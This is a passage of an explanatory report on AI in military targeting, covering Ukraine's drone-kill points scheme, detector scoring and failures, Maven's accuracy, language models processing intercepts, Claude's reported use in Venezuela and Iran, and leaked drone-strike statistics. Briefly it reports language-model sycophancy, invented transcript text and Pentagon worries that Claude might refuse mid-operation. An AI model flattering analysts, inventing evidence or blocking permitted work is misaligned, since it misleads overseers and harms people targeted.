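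Strike times are even harder to compare. New America put GIS Arta's time from acquiring a target to assigning a fire mission at as little as 30 to 45 seconds. In *What is the kill chain*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence gives 15 to 20 minutes or more for arranging artillery fire by hand. A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that the first artillery rounds used to come at least 20 minutes after a report and now come after three to five. Within hours, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* presented this one officer's estimate for artillery as a national figure for drones.

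### Points for confirmed hits

The videos reach Kyiv through a reward scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints. Units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on drones and other equipment in Brave1's online store. Front-line units have ordered more than $2 billion worth of goods there, as Mukhina (2026) reported for the news site Euromaidan Press.

In 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. Officials had by then raised the reward for killing a soldier from 2 points to 6, and they doubled it that fall. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report, gives 12 points for an infantryman and 24 for a drone pilot, though the full list of point values is now secret. In November 2026, Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7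 мільйона балів за бойові результати* valued the National Guard's 1.7 million points at $195 million, or about $115 a point. At that rate, the 12 points for killing an infantryman are worth almost $1,400 of equipment.

Officials use the scheme's videos to learn what units hit, where and with which drones, then change the point values, and units adjust what they target. Fedorov told the BBC, "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes." How much the point values change behavior is uncertain. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Brave1, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that officials raised the reward for hitting soldiers because Russia had pulled its vehicles back and was sending small infantry groups forward. Because of that shift, drone crews would have met more infantry even if the reward had stayed the same.

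In October 2025 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said that units could also earn points for reporting targets more than 20 kilometers beyond the front, with extra points if someone then hit the target. This rewards careful scouting but also gives observers a reason to label doubtful objects as targets. One soldier complained to the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits, and that some deliberately struck vehicles that were already disabled. Reviewers can reject such claims, but the ministry gives its hit totals without a rejection rate.

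The videos can show that a drone hit a particular man or vehicle, but they are less useful for judging whether it should have. In one clip that Washington Post reporters described, a Russian soldier sees the drone, throws his hands above his head and starts to run before the picture cuts out. A lawyer might ask whether he was trying to surrender, but the analysts' job is to verify the hit and award the points. The scheme discourages killing people who surrender, since a prisoner earns ten times as many points as a dead soldier. But a unit has no reason to submit a video of a strike on the wrong car, so the archive is a poor record of mistakes.

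### A front line compared with Gaza and Iran

Most of these strikes fall in a belt 18 to 24 miles wide along the front, where the base rate (the share of a population that belongs to the class being sought) is high. A howitzer in a tree line is military by nature, and a camera can usually show what it is. Lavender, by contrast, rated people who lived among Gaza's civilians, and no drone picture shows whether a man belongs to an armed group. American forces used Maven in Iran against targets far from any front line, where an out-of-date label on a building can matter more than a sharp image. Good results with Avengers would therefore be weak evidence about the use of Lavender in Gaza or Maven in Iran.

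They wouldn't cover all of Ukraine's strikes either, because its forces also attack refineries and air bases hundreds of miles inside Russia and must plan those attacks from other intelligence. Near the front, the label "car" is still ambiguous. Ukrainian troops are also at risk of friendly fire, and the screens that Méheut and Konovalova saw used orange frames where friend and foe were hard to tell apart. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian technology charity, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that tools like Delta had "dramatically reduced friendly fire", but the article gives no figures.

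### Who benefits from the accounts

Nearly everyone who describes Delta in detail wants it to succeed. Ukraine offers partners combat data and hopes for weapons, money and security guarantees in return. After meeting Palantir's chief executive in May 2026, Fedorov said that partners could train their models on data from a real war. Access to that data gives suppliers their own interest in favorable accounts of Delta. American officials use Delta to argue for reform at home. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told the Senate that it connects "every single drone", but Andreasen writes that some drones with their own detection software don't connect to it.

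Andreasen wants the US Army to license Delta, so he isn't neutral either. But he saw the system in use and reports weaknesses that don't help his case, such as the pilots' distrust of automatic tracking. Some Ukrainian specialists are harsher. One, Goncharuk, told Euromaidan Press that AI-based targeting "often failed to handle edge cases" and that drones guided by fiber-optic cable worked far better. His criticism concerns the software on attack drones, so it doesn't contradict the figures for Avengers.

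A 2025 exercise in Estonia with more than 16,000 troops provides some outside evidence. According to CEPA, ten Ukrainian specialists with Delta took part, and the drone forces "eliminated" two battalions in a day. The losses were simulated, and the result reflects the Ukrainians' roughly three years of experience in full-scale war and their opponents' inexperience with drones as much as any software. It also does not isolate Avengers' contribution. The "independent assessment" that the ministry cites for Delta examined cybersecurity.

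Foreign governments may soon be able to check more of the accounts of Ukraine's targeting software. Britain gained access to the Avengers Labs data in August 2026 and is considering using it for decision support and target identification, according to Rozouvan (2026) in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*. Germany is set to become the first NATO country to adopt Delta, Mukhina (2026) reported on November 24 in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*. German forces will be able to measure how well the software works in their own exercises, but the arrangement gives them no access to Ukraine's combat data.

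## Tests of image recognition on military targets

Ukraine's defence ministry gives a detection rate for Avengers but no false alarm rate, and most published figures for Maven don't include an explanation of how the testers counted. Open tests of similar software report both the false alarm rate and the counting method. Few of these tests use military footage, but they show which conditions make a detector fail and how badly it fails.

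### From labeled pictures to boxes on a screen

A detector learns from pictures in which people have marked the objects. *SkySeaLand* (2026), a public set of satellite images, contains views of airports, harbors and roads exported from Google Earth, with a labeled box drawn around every airplane, boat, car and ship. A second round of checks corrected misplaced boxes and wrong labels. During training, the detector adjusts its internal numbers until its boxes and labels come close to the human ones.

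Project Maven struggled to get images labeled accurately. Katrina Manson told The Wire China that the team first relied on volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. Companies then did the work with mixed success, and NGA now has a $700 million contract for labeling alone. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labeled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book.

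Aerial photographs are often too large for a detector to process whole, so software cuts them into tiles. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), which tests drone software for search and rescue, splits each 12-megapixel photograph into 20 overlapping tiles. The detector returns boxes for each tile, each with a label and a confidence score. The software drops boxes that score below the decision threshold and merges duplicates where tiles overlap.

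Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's first algorithms in Somalia treated every video frame as a separate picture, so the boxes marking objects flickered on and off. The algorithms also marked nearly everything, and the analysts soon stopped using them. Tracking software reduces the flicker by linking boxes in successive frames that probably show the same object. The shape of the marker also mattered, because a solid blob could hide a weapon on someone's shoulder.

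Change detection software aligns images of one place taken at different times and marks what differs, such as vehicles gathering at a previously empty site. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, wanted Maven to flag such anomalies as well as known objects. In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025), he gave the examples of a truck in an unexpected place and a weapons plant that suddenly becomes busy. A detected change is not necessarily military, since a harvest or construction work can also bring trucks to an empty field.

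### How testers score a detector

Testers first check whether the model's box is close enough to the one a human drew. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, and usually require at least 0.5. Small objects fail this test more easily because the same error in pixels lowers the ratio more. If a box is shifted five pixels along the length of a truck, the ratio is 0.92 for a truck 120 pixels long but only 0.41 for one 12 pixels long.

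They then count. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Suppose that a set of images contains four trucks and a detector returns five boxes:

| Confidence score | Correct? | Precision down to this row | Recall down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 100% | 25% |
| 0.85 | yes | 100% | 50% |
| 0.75 | no | 67% | 50% |
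| 0.65 | yes | 75% | 75% |
| 0.40 | no | 60% | 75% |

With a threshold of 0.8, every box the detector draws is correct, but it misses two of the four trucks. With a threshold of 0.6, it finds three of the trucks and adds one false alarm.

Average precision combines the whole list into one number. In its simplest form, testers take the precision at each correct box, count zero for each truck the detector missed, and average over the real trucks, which here gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4, or 69 percent. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of these results across classes. If the same detector scored 31 percent on tanks, its mAP would be 50 percent. This score would combine results across all thresholds, while a unit in the field uses only one, and it would not mean that the detector finds half of all objects.

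### Small objects, bad light and deception

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) describes the public test closest to battlefield conditions. A team from European research institutes and arms companies ran eight families of public detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage. The frames showed people, cars, T-72 tanks and other armored vehicles, some in Norwegian snow and some in French rain. The footage has never been public, so no model could have trained on it.

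The best detector reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 29 percent. Accuracy varied widely with object size. On a stricter measure that also requires closer overlap between the predicted and actual locations, the best result for large objects was 59 percent, but no model passed 10 percent on small objects seen from the air. Small objects are those under 32 by 32 pixels, which includes most vehicles in a satellite image.

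These scores understate what an army could achieve, because the researchers deliberately used models without military training. Some boxes also scored lower because they left out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter to an artillery officer. But the test was easier than targeting in one important way, because it put tanks and family cars in a single "vehicle" class.

The obvious remedy is to train on military images, but these are scarce. Developers can't photograph Russian missile launchers as freely as driverless car companies photograph pedestrians. According to *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the most cited radar dataset of vehicles dates from 1995 and covers ten types.

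Other tests start with clear images and degrade them. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applied 12 kinds of damage to overhead images. One detector's mean average precision fell from 70 percent to 66 under simulated cloud or haze, but to 53 when the image scale changed, as happens when an aircraft flies at a different height.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani set each detector's threshold on clear pictures and kept it unchanged, as a search team would have to. On one of their two image sets, simulated rain reduced the three detectors' recall by at most 11 percent. Light as dim as dusk reduced recall to zero on both sets. In 300 real night photographs, the detectors found 2 of 759 people. Training on artificially darkened pictures improved detection in other such pictures but not in the real night photographs.

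Military aircraft also carry infrared cameras and radar, so this collapse is weak evidence of how well they search at night. The type of failure matters more, because an operator can see a misplaced box, but a frame full of undetected people looks the same as an empty one.

In war, the enemy also tries to cause errors. Early research fooled image classifiers by slightly altering every pixel, which RAND considers impractical in the field because an enemy is unlikely to gain access to the sensor. A large printed patch with a colorful pattern can fool a classifier when placed on a physical object. Older tricks, such as inflatable decoys, may be enough. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2020, the corps's software and staff found an inflatable tank in satellite images and passed its position to a Marine missile unit, according to Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize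 Targeting with Maven Smart System*. The tank was a practice target, but in a war the same detection would have wasted a missile on a decoy.

Software can still detect some concealed people. During a live raid in Somalia, one of Maven's algorithms marked a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

### Maven's reported accuracy

Sources disagree about how accurate Maven was at first. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report of about 80 percent accuracy a week into the first combat trials. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, writes that more than half of the early detections were wrong. These figures could both be true if the first covered clearly visible objects and the second covered everything the software marked, but neither account explains how its figure was measured.

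The best case for combining software with people comes from a 2021 test by the XVIII Airborne Corps. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan said that the algorithms alone had a precision of 44 percent and human analysts about 85 percent. Analysts who used the software to decide where to look exceeded 95 percent, and the work took about an hour instead of more than five. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI* reported these results but not the number of images or objects in the test. O'Callaghan also said that an analyst no longer has to search 700 square kilometers of imagery. This saves time, but it also means that nobody may look at the places where the software missed something.

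The best-known comparison came in 2024, when Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the corps's analysts. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report, adds that the training images were mostly of deserts. The 60 percent figure may not show improvement over the 44 percent from three years earlier, because the earlier figure is for precision and the later one may measure something else.

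Maven performed much worse when real images differed from its training images, a mismatch engineers call domain shift. Algorithms that had worked in the desert scored 30 percent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green. In Ukraine, scores dropped to between 10 and 30 percent. The software failed in snow and could not tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, which made it useless for assessing damage. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that the Americans collected pictures of the Russian column near Kyiv and had the suppliers retrain the models, sometimes overnight. Scores recovered, though Manson gives no final figure. An army can probably fix this kind of failure during a long war, but it may have only the old model in the first days.

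An image recognition program's confidence scores may not reveal its errors. In a 2021 US Air Force test, developers had trained an experimental program on a single missile seen at an oblique angle, then gave it several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25 percent of the time, but its scores implied 90 percent accuracy. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported that Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data. With scores like these, requiring a higher score to accept an identification would have removed few of the errors.

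Later official statements contain fewer numbers. In 2024 Brigadier General John Cogbill gave Maven Smart System a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. He said that staff checked the software's labels every 90 days against a 2020 baseline and found an improvement each time, but he didn't say how large. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the agency has improved its models "to meet or exceed human" performance, also without figures. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025), the agency's director told an industry audience that nothing in targeting is more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. He then gave a figure for speed, saying that delays in running the models had fallen 80 percent in a year. He also announced that NGA had accredited its first two models, but didn't give their error rates.

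Image recognition has improved quickly since 2021, so the 60 percent figure is a poor guide to what Maven can do in late 2026. *Sensing the Threat* (2026), a report from SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants faster adoption, calls computer vision "mature" and says the remaining problem is getting agencies to use it. Manson, however, told The Wire China in 2026 that models for recognizing Chinese warships still fell short despite an enormous amount of data, and that a drop of ocean spray on a boat's only camera could interrupt tracking. Computer vision may be mature for some tasks and not others, but the two views are hard to reconcile without published error rates for each task.

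### A search of 700 square kilometers

A hypothetical search of O'Callaghan's 700 square kilometers shows what a low rate of false alarms means in practice. Suppose each pixel of a satellite image covers a 30-centimeter square of ground, and the software uses tiles of 640 by 640 pixels, the image size in Liezenga and colleagues' test. Each tile then covers a square 192 meters on a side, so the search requires about 19,000 tiles. An eight-meter truck appears as a patch of roughly 27 by 8 pixels.

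The detector makes one false alarm per 100 tiles and finds 80 percent of real military trucks. On a benchmark with one truck in each of 100 tiles, it would return 80 correct boxes and one false one, for a precision of 99 percent.

When the search area contains only 20 military trucks, the same detector finds 16 of them and returns about 190 false boxes, so precision falls to 8 percent. If analysts then rejected 95 percent of the false boxes and kept every real truck, nine or ten false targets would remain along with the 16 trucks.

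The detector would still be worth having, because checking 206 boxes at 30 seconds each takes less than two hours, while looking at every tile for five seconds would take more than 26. But the number of false boxes grows with the area searched and with every new image. An area 100 times larger would produce 19,000 false boxes in a single pass. Whitworth said that NGA's software returns millions of detections a day, but he did not say how many are false.

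### What a detector cannot tell

A detector can detect a shape that resembles a tank but can't determine whose tank it is, and in Ukraine both armies use the T-72. It also can't establish whether a man belongs to an armed group or what a building is used for, which was the question at Minab. Whitworth told Defense One that separating combatants from non-combatants takes "layers" of information and corroboration. Phone records and other data can supply some of that, but they have errors of their own.

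Benchmarks leave most of this out. Their makers also tend to choose clear images. The *SkySeaLand* team, for example, removed those with heavy cloud or noise. Video can inflate scores if nearly identical frames end up in both the training set and the test set, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani took care to prevent. The scoring gives all mistakes the same weight, so calling a school bus a tank lowers a detector's score no more than calling a rock a tank.

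The harm from a given error rate therefore depends on where the software is used. A missile that misses a warship, for example, will probably hit water. People involved in US planning told Manson that they would accept more mistakes in a war at sea than in a city, provided civilian ships had been given time to leave the area.

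## Language and speech models in intelligence and targeting

Evidence that a man belongs to an armed group often comes from intercepted calls, text messages and written reports, and armies collect far more of these than their linguists can review. Speech-recognition models turn recordings into text. Large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of writing to predict which words come next, so they can translate, summarize and answer questions. Their mistakes are harder to notice than those of software that detects objects in images. Anyone looking at an aerial image can see that the software has marked a shed by mistake, but a reader can't tell from the wording of a summary that a sentence is false.

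### From a phone call to a target file

In this hypothetical example, an army is intercepting a man's calls. On one call, he tells his cousin about a neighbor who may belong to an armed group. He says, "They say he's with them, but I don't believe it. He fixes their generators."

A speech model transcribes the call. Testers usually score transcripts by word error rate, the number of words replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. The two sentences have 14 words in English, so a transcript that left out only "don't" would have an error rate of 7 percent. That would be a good score for a noisy phone line, but the caller would seem to believe the rumor. This mistake is easy to make in Palestinian Arabic, where a speaker can negate some verbs with just a final "sh" sound. Speech models can also produce sentences that nobody spoke. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025),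 in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI has acknowledged this fault in its Whisper model and that the invented text sometimes includes violent rhetoric. An invented threat in an intelligence file does more damage than gibberish because readers can mistake it for evidence.

Another model translates the transcript for analysts who don't know Arabic. Slang and dialect are harder to translate because most written Arabic is formal. When a word has both an everyday and a military meaning, a model trained on intelligence reports may be biased toward the military one.

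The call is now one text among millions. When an analyst searches for mentions of the armed group, the software returns this passage but is much less likely to return the neighbor's calls about his children or his rent. The results are therefore skewed toward incriminating material, even when every one of them is accurate.

Next, a language model condenses the results. It might write that the neighbor "reportedly belongs to the group and maintains its generators", which leaves out the caller's doubt. If a second model then summarizes 50 such summaries, it may also drop "reportedly". Losing this doubt matters legally because repairing generators for an armed group does not make a civilian a fighter.

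Software also links the names, phone numbers and places in different reports. It can mistake two men who share a name for one person, or make a rumor appear to have three independent sources because three people repeated it on the phone.

Finally, a model drafts the target file and may rank the neighbor among other candidates. Language models tend to agree with their users, a fault researchers call sycophancy. If an analyst asks what shows that the man is a member, the draft will probably list the supporting evidence and omit the rest. Asking for evidence on both sides would help, but it can't restore a doubt that an earlier summary removed.

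Small error rates add up over these steps. If transcription, translation, summary, linking and drafting each preserved a passage's meaning 97 percent of the time, and nobody corrected errors in between, about one passage in seven would reach the file with its meaning changed. A reviewer could catch most of these errors by going back to the recording, but that would take up the linguist's time that the software was meant to save.

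### Israel's archive of Palestinian calls

Israel is the best-documented case of this kind of processing. According to The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, an August 2025 investigation with two Israeli outlets, the signals intelligence unit Unit 8200 began using a new system in 2022 to record and store millions of mobile phone calls that Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank made each day. The unit kept the recordings in a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. JNS, an American news agency, put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes.

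The investigation's title refers to the system's reported capacity. If calls averaged one minute, more than 2,000 people would each need a full eight-hour shift to listen to one hour's calls at that rate. An army that keeps such an archive needs software to use most of it.

Mednick and colleagues reviewed internal company data on the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI products. In March 2024, the military used the companies' AI nearly 200 times as much as it had just before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, though the increase could be less dramatic than it sounds if the starting level was very low. The data showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI models, but didn't identify the models, so it isn't known whether Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, handled any of the intercepts. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military, which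 bought access through Microsoft.

An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he used Azure to search large collections of text, for example to find a conversation between two people in a 50-page document. He said the software could also find people giving each other directions, and the army could then compare those passages with its own AI systems to work out a location. This is the clearest public account of commercial language tools contributing to targeting, though it comes from one anonymous officer.

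Officers also described how errors can go unnoticed. A person's profile lists the times of intercepted calls and the names and numbers of those on the line, but an analyst must take an extra step to hear the audio or read a translated transcript. The military says that someone who knows Arabic should check translations. One intelligence officer had nevertheless seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. Mednick and colleagues do not say how often this happened. The military told them that its AI tools produce more targets faster without losing accuracy, but it gave no figures.

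Unit 8200 has tried to fix the dialect problem by building its own language model. In +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation from March 2025, a source said that the unit had trained the model on 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, said in a public lecture in 2024 that the unit built it because existing models could process standard Arabic but not spoken dialects. OpenAI had also refused the unit direct access to its model. The Jerusalem Post adds that the training material included Lebanese dialects.

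Calls of no intelligence value were useful for training the model because they show how people talk, and there is little of this material on the internet. A security source gave the example of someone telling a friend to come outside because they are waiting by the school. Better knowledge of dialect should reduce transcription and translation errors, but a model can still produce a false answer. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, warned that such models often give answers that make no sense. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether the army had deployed it.

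According to +972 Magazine, smaller models were already in use to sort intercepts, transcribe spoken Arabic and translate it into Hebrew. Commanders in the West Bank can therefore read intercepts without knowing Arabic or waiting for Unit 8200's language centers, but this also removes a step where a linguist might have noticed a mistake. One model flags people whose words suggest "troublemaking". The magazine's sources connected these tools mainly with arrests, and said the growing number of suspects was a more pressing problem than the models' accuracy. Their accounts are good evidence of what the software can do with an intercepted call, but weaker evidence of its role in air strikes on Gaza.

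Microsoft's response concerned surveillance more than targeting. In May 2025 the company acknowledged that it had sold advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war, but said an internal review had found "no evidence" that anyone had used Azure to target or harm people (Associated Press, in the Manila Bulletin, 2025). On September 25, after the Guardian's investigation, Microsoft disabled some of the military's subscriptions. Davies and Abraham (2025) report in *Israel/OPT* that Microsoft told Israeli officials the unit had broken the company's terms of service by storing the surveillance data in Azure. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote to employees that the company does not provide technology "to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians" (quoted in Jewish News, *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*).

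Neither the withdrawal nor the earlier review therefore shows whether Azure helped to choose targets. The withdrawal was also partial. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups called on Microsoft to suspend all business that contributes to abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. Losing the subscriptions may have made the archive harder to store and search, but Unit 8200 could presumably keep using models it runs on its own computers.

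### Claude's reported role in Venezuela and Iran

American forces used a commercial language model, Claude, more directly, inside Maven Smart System. Klare dates its introduction to late 2024, while GZERO Media (2026) says it had been used there on classified networks since July 2025. The earlier date may refer to technical integration and the later one to wider use. GZERO Media, introducing an interview with Katrina Manson, also says that language models let the military process five times as many targets a day. "Process" could mean reading the files, nominating the targets or approving them, and a fivefold increase in careful approvals would be much more surprising than one in reading.

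US forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro on January 3, 2026. Axios reported that the military had used Claude both in preparing for the operation and during it, but could not confirm what the model did. The military had previously used Claude to analyze satellite images and intelligence, so Claude may have done similar work during the raid, but no public evidence shows that it recommended any person or object for attack.

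Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" in the war with Iran, which began on February 28. "Target identification" could mean either finding a depot's name in reports or proposing to bomb the depot. Futurism, in *Killer Claude*, chose the stronger reading and described the same report as being about the use of Claude "to select attack targets".

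The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, reports that Maven suggested targets during the planning, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Two people familiar with its use said the combination of Maven and Claude had sped up the campaign and turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. The article attributes the suggestions to Maven and doesn't separate Claude's work from that of the other software.

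Klare gives the language model the largest role. He writes that commanders could use the combined system to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system could review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. He cites no source for this passage, although elsewhere in the article he quotes officials on what Maven does as a whole.

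The main opposing account is *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor. The article says that Claude scans and summarizes relevant documents, while Maven itself can suggest targets and help staff rank the ways to hit them. Albergotti adds that language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. He relied on former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign, but didn't attribute the description of Claude to a specific source. His sources may also have had reasons to play down AI's role after reports, since largely abandoned, that Claude had chosen the school in Minab.

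These accounts differ less than they first appear to. The Post's sources and Albergotti both describe Maven as the system that suggests targets, and neither identifies a target that Claude proposed by itself. Most plausibly, Claude mainly read and summarized documents, while other parts of Maven stored the coordinates and managed the workflow. Staff may also have asked Claude to sort or rank candidate targets, which would fit Klare's description, but no named official has confirmed this.

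Even the narrower role could affect who or what an officer attacks. If a summary wrongly states that a warehouse holds missiles, a ranking program that works correctly will still move the warehouse up the list. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. That assurance does not cover the summary the officer relies on, and an officer who has only minutes may never open the documents behind it.

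### Terms of use and the replacement of Claude

Anthropic's terms did not forbid this work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court ruling, says the company had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. As worded, the first ban apparently did not cover using Claude to help propose targets, as long as a human decided on the attack.

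Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by February 27, 2026, and the company refused. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official complained that the limits of the bans were unclear and that Claude might unexpectedly block some uses. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, became worried after Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the Maduro raid. He feared that the software might refuse during the next operation and that this could put troops at risk. Anthropic called its question to Palantir routine.

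In March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision two to one on September 25, although in August a California court had set aside a separate designation made under another law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

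The Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's models before the outcome was known. Michael said in September that all work on Maven Smart System had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre (2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*).

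Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, "way faster" than both. A comparison more relevant to targeting would measure accuracy by giving each model the same intercepts and reports, whose contents linguists had already established, and counting the statements it invented, reversed or stripped of a caveat. Michael gave no such error counts. They are more necessary after the change of model, because officers who had learned where Claude's summaries tended to go wrong can't assume that its replacements make the same kinds of errors.

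## Leaked files on phone-data targeting and the statistics of error

Armies can also pick out people from phone metadata, such as who called whom, when and from where, without knowing what anyone said. Nobody has to transcribe or translate metadata, so software can compare millions of phones by where they travel and how their owners use them. Most of what the public knows about metadata's role in killing comes from classified American files leaked between 2013 and 2015. The files are old, but they include error rates for software that classifies people.

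### Strikes on names, patterns and phones

A personality strike targets a particular person, whom senior officials have usually approved by name. The attackers may choose the right man but kill someone else who is carrying his phone. A signature strike targets unidentified people because their behavior fits a pattern linked to militants, such as armed men training at a remote camp. The CIA carried out signature strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas. In these strikes, the attackers may kill the people they were watching but be mistaken about what those people were doing.

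Phone data can contribute to both. The Intercept (2014), an American news site, described how US forces tracked a named person's phone. It drew on National Security Agency (NSA) documents and on an anonymous former drone operator for the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs secret raids and strikes. The process had four steps:

1. Analysts tie a SIM card or handset to the person.
2. A drone carries a device that imitates a cell tower, and the phone connects to it without its owner noticing.
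3. The drone circles and measures the signal's strength from one position after another. Each reading gives a rough distance, as Schneier on Security's *Everything We Know About How the NSA Tracks People's Physical Location* explains, and together they narrow the phone's position to within 30 feet.
4. A camera watches the spot until a crew fires a missile or soldiers raid the building.

The first step, linking a phone to a person, is the weakest. The former operator said that the NSA built up a picture of a person's voice, friends, commander and subordinates, and that it was "not always correct". Even a correct link could become outdated, so locating a phone to within 30 feet did not establish that the target was holding it. Some targets used as many as 16 SIM cards. Taliban leaders sometimes put everyone's cards in a bag at a meeting, mixed them up and handed them out again. People unaware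 of the tracking lent their phones to relatives.

The operator estimated that phone tracking triggered almost 90 percent of the high-value missions he worked on in Afghanistan. He credited it with killing people who helped organize bomb attacks on US forces, but said it had "absolutely" killed innocent people too. He gave no count of either group, so his account is more useful for understanding how such errors arose than how common they were.

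### Operation Haymaker and the unidentified dead

In October 2015 The Intercept published the "Drone Papers", a set of slides from an anonymous source in the intelligence community. One article in the series, The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, covers Operation Haymaker, a hunt for Taliban and al Qaeda members in northeastern Afghanistan in 2012 and early 2013. The source said that every mission had one person as its target. The military recorded a "jackpot" when it got that person, and used the label EKIA, "enemy killed in action", for people it killed. The slides give these figures for five months of 2012:

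| | Ground raids | Airstrikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| Jackpots | 13 | 19 |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |
| Stated success rate | 48% | 70% |

The raids also captured 61 people. The success rate is jackpots divided by missions, so a strike that killed its target and ten other people counted as a full success. Over 14 months, airstrikes killed 219 people and produced about 35 jackpots.

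The Intercept concluded that nearly nine out of ten people who died in the airstrikes were not the intended targets. The slides don't show whether the 155 dead include the 19 jackpots. Other people made up 88 percent of the dead if they do and 89 percent if they don't.

Many readers wrongly took the figure to mean that nine out of ten of those killed were civilians. Jurecic (2015), in *What The Intercept Found in “The Drone Papers”*, objected that men who die in a commander's convoy are probably fighters too, and that an unidentified combatant is very different from a noncombatant. Her argument is convincing for a convoy but less so for a family compound. The slides don't show which case was more common, because EKIA covered both.

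According to the source, the military recorded a dead man as an enemy unless evidence proved that he was not of military age or was not an unlawful combatant. Jurecic notes that this fits a 2012 New York Times report that the government counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless it had proof to the contrary. The source was one critic of the program, and the special operations command in Afghanistan declined to comment.

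The file on Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander, shows how uncertain even a named target's death could be. The strike request of October 30, 2012 listed confidence between nine and ten on a ten-point scale. It required a match with signals intelligence, continuous video and a visual identification within 24 hours of the strike. A drone crew then killed a man in a white cap outside a compound where Munib was known to sleep. The report recorded one enemy killed but said confirmation that he was Munib was still pending. NATO later announced that Afghan and coalition forces had killed Munib, but dated his death several days after the drone strike, so either the announcement was misleading or the drone crew had killed somebody else.

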